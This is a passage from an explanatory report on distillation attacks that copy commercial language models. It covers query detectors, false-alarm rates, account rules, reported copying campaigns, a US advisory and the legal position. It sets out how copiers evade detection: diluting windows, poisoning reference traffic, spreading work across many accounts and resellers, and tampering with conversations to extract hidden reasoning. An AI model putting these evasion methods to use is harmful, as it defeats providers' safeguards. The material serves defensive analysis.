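The accuser can be dishonest too, which is the subject of *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024). With a watermark, the simplest way to cheat would be to choose the key after seeing the suspect's output. Each new key gives new green lists and a new p-value, and the lowest p-value among a million random keys will be about one in a million, whatever the text. An accuser who presented only the key with that p-value would seem to have strong evidence against a model that had copied nothing. A p-value can therefore support a claim only if the provider can show that it fixed the key and the test before it looked at the suspect model.

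## Traffic detection, account rules and law

A watermark can reveal copying only after the copy exists, but a provider sees the prompts as they arrive, along with the account, payment details and internet address behind each one. It can use this information to detect copying early, restrict suspicious accounts, and identify someone to sue.

### What query detectors measure

A single extraction query usually looks harmless. A question about a train that leaves at 9:40 could come from a pupil or from someone building a training set. Query detectors therefore analyse prompts in groups. They first convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of prompts with similar meanings.

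PRADA, from 2019, measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier query from the same account. It was developed for image classifiers, where these distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers but not for copiers who send artificially constructed images. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of nearly identical queries, because many attacks on image classifiers send long series of slightly different images.

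Neither method carries over well to language. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both on text in close to their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%, so neither detector distinguished attackers from ordinary users.

Their own detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It compares a window of incoming prompts with a reference window of past traffic that the provider believes to be ordinary. A kernel function scores the similarity of any two prompts, from 1 for identical embeddings down to nearly 0 for distant ones. The test then combines three averages:

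$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{WW} + \bar{k}_{RR} - 2\,\bar{k}_{WR}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{WW}$ is the average similarity between two prompts in the incoming window, $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the same average for the reference window, and $\bar{k}_{WR}$ is the average similarity between a prompt from one window and a prompt from the other. If both windows contain the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and cancel out.

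The provider needs no examples of attacks to set the alarm threshold. It compares many pairs of ordinary windows and uses the score that only 5% of the pairs exceed. In the tests, however, only 0.3% of ordinary windows raised an alarm, probably because the detector averages each incoming window's score over 20 reference windows, which removes much of the chance variation.

### How ordinary traffic hides a copier

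Suppose two ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.30, two of the copier's prompts 0.50, and one of each 0.25. A window that contains only the copier's prompts then has an MMD² of 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30 relative to ordinary traffic. If the copier's prompts make up a share ρ of the window and the rest are ordinary, the window's average position in the embedding space moves a fraction ρ of the way from the ordinary average to the copier's. MMD² is a squared distance, so it falls to ρ² × 0.30.

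The table shows this invented score next to the detection rates that Liu, Guo and Dong measured with windows of 1,500 prompts:

| Copier's share of the window | Score in the invented example | Windows detected in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.019 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.003 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 0.00075 | 59.0% |

Larger windows make copying easier to detect, because chance variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts. On five of the datasets, when a copier sent 5% of the prompts, the detector caught 1.2% of windows of 100 prompts and 74.4% of windows of 1,500.

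Large windows are hard to fill from one account, though. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described how three Chinese companies had copied Claude through more than 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, less than half of a 1,500-prompt window. The provider can pool prompts from several accounts, but then other customers' prompts dilute the copier's. Anthropic also described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests.

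The tests are also easier than real traffic in two ways. In most of them, the ordinary prompts came from a single dataset, such as film reviews, and many of the attack prompts came from Wikipedia text, so the detector may partly have learned to tell one subject from another. The ordinary windows in the false-alarm test also came from the same dataset as the reference traffic, so the 0.3% doesn't account for customers who start doing something new. A company that launches an application and sends thousands of prompts built from one template could look much like a copier.

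The reference traffic may also already contain attack prompts. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 1% of it with such prompts, the detection rate at a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they replaced 5%, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows.

A copier can choose prompts closer to ordinary traffic to make detection harder, but this can also make the student less accurate. In a test on classifying film reviews, such prompts lowered detection at the 5% share from 84% to between 70% and 78%, and lowered the student's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Once the copier's share reached 10%, the detector still flagged every window. The student learned only one simple classification task, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different for a copier who wants general ability.

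### Generated follow-ups and ordinary questions

MEA-Bench tested the same three detectors on QEDKS's templated and follow-up prompts and on SeqKD's fixed pool of mostly real user instructions. Two of the MMD detector's authors also worked on MEA-Bench, so this is partly a test of their own method.

| | QEDKS batches detected | SeqKD batches detected | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
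| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT caught all the generated traffic and almost none of the ordinary-looking traffic. Liu and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond to how a copier writes queries and can't detect what the copier intends to do with the replies.

The test was small, with only 20 batches of each kind of attack and four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% is therefore one ordinary batch out of four. The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, because a detector that flagged half of all ordinary batches would still pass all four about 6% of the time. Each batch had 50 prompts, a thirtieth of the window size in the main MMD experiments, which may have made the fixed-pool prompts harder to detect.

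SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD can all train on the same stored replies to the same fixed prompts, so a query detector can't tell which of them is being used. A method that uses the target as a judge would be easier to detect because it sends many grading requests.

### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if copiers are rare. Suppose a provider checks one window from each of 100,000 accounts, and that 0.3% of ordinary accounts raise an alarm:

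| Accounts that are copying | False alarms | Alarms that are right if the detector catches every copier | Alarms that are right if it catches 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 297 | 77% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 2% |

If one customer in 1,000 is a copier, three in four alarms flag an innocent customer. A more sensitive detector can produce a much larger share of false alarms. Another method that Liu, Guo and Dong tested caught 70.5% of windows at the 5% share but also flagged 14.2% of ordinary ones. At the same rate of copying, about one in 200 of its alarms would be correct.

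Repeated checks add false alarms. If a provider checked every account daily for 100 days and the errors were independent, 26% of innocent accounts would raise at least one alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most random errors, but it wouldn't help a customer whose legitimate work is unusual every day.

An alarm is therefore a reason to look at other evidence. Anthropic attributed its February cases using internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, none of which the published detectors use. Combining such signals could make false alarms much rarer, but outsiders can't measure the reduction.

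### What account rules make more expensive

Account rules affect the copier's costs in a simple way. If opening an account costs $c_a$ and the copier gets n replies before losing it, each reply costs

$$c_{reply} = c_{query} + \frac{c_a}{n}$$

Identity checks raise $c_a$, the cost of each account, because the copier must make or buy more convincing false identities. Fast bans lower $n$, the number of replies each account yields. If an account costs 5 dollars and yields 670 replies, accounts add less than a cent to the cost of each reply, or about 120,000 dollars for 16 million replies. If the provider closes accounts after 50 replies, the accounts needed for 16 million replies cost 1.6 million dollars. Either figure may be small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so the rules probably slow large-scale copying more than they prevent it.

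Rate limits work only when combined with identity checks. At a hypothetical limit of 500 requests a day, collecting a million replies would take one account five and a half years, but 200 accounts could do it in ten days. Someone copying only a narrow ability would never reach the limit. LoRD's main experiments used 16 or 64 queries per task, which a free trial could supply.

Regional limits add the cost of a reseller for extractors they exclude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere with majority Chinese ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* put Anthropic's lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours of the change, the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) offered Claude's customers tools for switching to its own model.

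Account bans don't always last. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned its accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and later used consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's traffic also went through a service that keeps no record of prompts, so a query detector can't examine them afterwards. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. An identity check doesn't prevent this, because the account belongs to a genuine customer.

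Newer rules protect the model's reasoning. Claude's API returns this reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue. Copiers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to get at the reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can't make such changes on several recent models, and that no account can on the two newest. Four of the models also accept reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, so a copier can't move stored transcripts to a new account after a ban.

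Ordinary developers whose programs shorten old messages or change the available tools during a conversation now get an error unless they adapt those programs. They can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but this can make the model write many more tokens, which the developers pay for.

Companies can also make copying harder by sharing information. A copier banned by one company can move to another, or split the work so that each company sees only a little of it. If the companies exchange payment details, addresses and account patterns, an account network that one of them discovers becomes less useful to the copier at all of them. Anthropic reports sharing such indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says that partners who had seen the same behaviour helped to confirm some of its attributions.

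### Conversations that someone else collected

Account rules bind the account holder. Someone who buys or downloads a collection of conversations never sends a query, so the provider has no account to check, limit or close. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained student models partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a public website. A reseller of model access could build a much larger collection, because every prompt and reply passes through its servers.

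The prompts in such a collection also look ordinary, because people wrote them to get something done. The provider can still influence what the copier gets by withholding the reasoning or watermarking the text, since these measures change the reply itself.

A copier who buys conversations loses control over the questions. If the collection contains little advanced mathematics, the student won't learn much of it. The copier also can't ask the target about the student's own answers, which rules out the rubric method and other methods that use the target as a judge. LoRD, SODA and GAD remain possible because they need only stored replies from the target.

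### What the companies and agencies have reported

Most of what is publicly known about large-scale copying comes from the companies that say they were copied. Anthropic's February account gave these details:

| | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, rewording politically sensitive replies | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that led to individual researchers |
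| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

The grading requests are the closest thing in this record to a reinforcement-style method in real use. Anthropic says that they made Claude work as a reward model, the role the target plays in rubric-based distillation. It adds that copiers collect tasks for reinforcement learning as well as replies for direct training. If this account is right, at least some of the companies were not relying on cross-entropy alone. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

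OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told the US House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' replies.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies in Anthropic's account. The agencies claim that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

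The dates in the agencies' claim about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to build the original version. The list could refer to later updates of V3 and R1, but the end date would still be wrong, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025.

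The agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has some support from Anthropic, which mentioned one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos models. This isn't an independent check, because the agencies may have got their information from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's claim of 90% to 99% less extraction

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens that copiers extract from Claude to between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier level. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% and reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying.

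The safeguards include classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning, tighter usage limits for accounts that persist, and, since 24 September, charges for some blocked requests. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes bans that came less than two hours after copying began, and one laboratory that sent 12,000 requests, each with a different approach. Charging for blocked requests makes such experiments more expensive, but a few legitimate customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocked by mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block 10,000 of every ten million legitimate requests.

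These are Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited them. They cover only reasoning, and only on Anthropic's platform. If the count depends on the same classifiers that block the requests, it leaves out whatever the classifiers miss. Some copying may also have moved to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model.

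Anthropic expects its contest with attackers to continue, and admits that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. It has a commercial interest in the claim, but the measures also cost it money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

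### Disputes over the accusations

The accused companies have answered only part of this. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters in October. DeepSeek had replied to an earlier accusation by OpenAI in its exchanges with Nature's reviewers, which the journal published with the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, which contain some machine-written text. Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see DeepSeek's training data or the American companies' request records.

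Some observers question how much copying contributed to the accused companies' models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, treated this as the central question when Anthropic made its February accusation. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, about one part in 50,000 of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But the experiments with small sets of reasoning traces suggest that a little copied text can have a large effect on a model that already has the underlying knowledge. Training the same model with and without the copied replies would measure the effect of copying directly, but only the accused companies could do that.

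Anthropic has its own reasons to argue that the effect is large. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it writes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. On this view, the progress doesn't show that the controls have failed, and the controls also limit copying at scale, which needs advanced chips. But if a company can buy much of a frontier model's ability through an API, chip controls may hold it back less than their supporters hope.

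Another objection is that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. The judge had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so it needed no permission. AI companies rely on that principle, and a copier could argue that it also covers learning from a model's replies. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms, which is narrower than this objection suggests. The company accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) also asked where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

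### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Anthropic's February post calls the copying illicit, but the rules it cites are Anthropic's own terms of service and regional restrictions. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the venture fund Variant, reads the post as effectively claiming that distilling a competitor's model is illegal, and examines whether it is. Under US law, this depends on how the copier got the model's replies.

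Breach of contract is the most direct legal claim. Anthropic's terms prohibit this kind of distillation, so a customer who accepts them and then copies the model has broken an agreement. The provider still has to show who was behind the account, prove its losses and enforce the judgment, which may be difficult against a company in China. Someone who obtained the conversations from a third party may never have accepted the terms. Copyright law can also block a contract claim. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal court in California held that copyright law overrode X's claims against a company that had collected public posts by X's users. An AI company's claim differs because its customers agree to the terms before they receive any replies, but a defendant would probably still raise the argument.

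Copyright offers little protection for a model's replies. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, so text that a model writes from a short prompt usually has no copyright owner. The student's developer also doesn't copy the target's parameters or code, which copyright might protect.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Ordinary replies are a weak basis for a claim, because the provider gives them to every customer. Hidden reasoning is a stronger basis, especially when the provider encrypts it and the copier uses false identities to reach it. A court could also object to the scale of the collection. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal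 appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes by machine might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

A provider that wants a legal remedy therefore has reasons to hide its model's reasoning, verify its customers and keep records, whatever effect these steps have on the copier's student model. The records would also support a watermark-based claim by showing that the accused company received the marked text.

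### US government measures

In the September advisory, which creates no new offence, NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American AI companies monitor accounts and networks for unusual use and share what they find with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They suggest looking for simple signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance or a subscription with far more use than one person could generate.

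Their remaining recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, which would put anti-distillation methods into general use. The base-rate problem is more serious here than with bans, because banned customers know they have lost their accounts and can appeal, while customers who receive slightly worse answers may never find out. In the earlier example with one copier in 1,000 accounts, three quarters of the accounts receiving altered replies would belong to innocent customers.

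The US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations, according to The Tribune. Anthropic says that Zhipu developed those skills partly by copying American models. The assessment supports the concern about what the model can do, but it can't show where those abilities came from.
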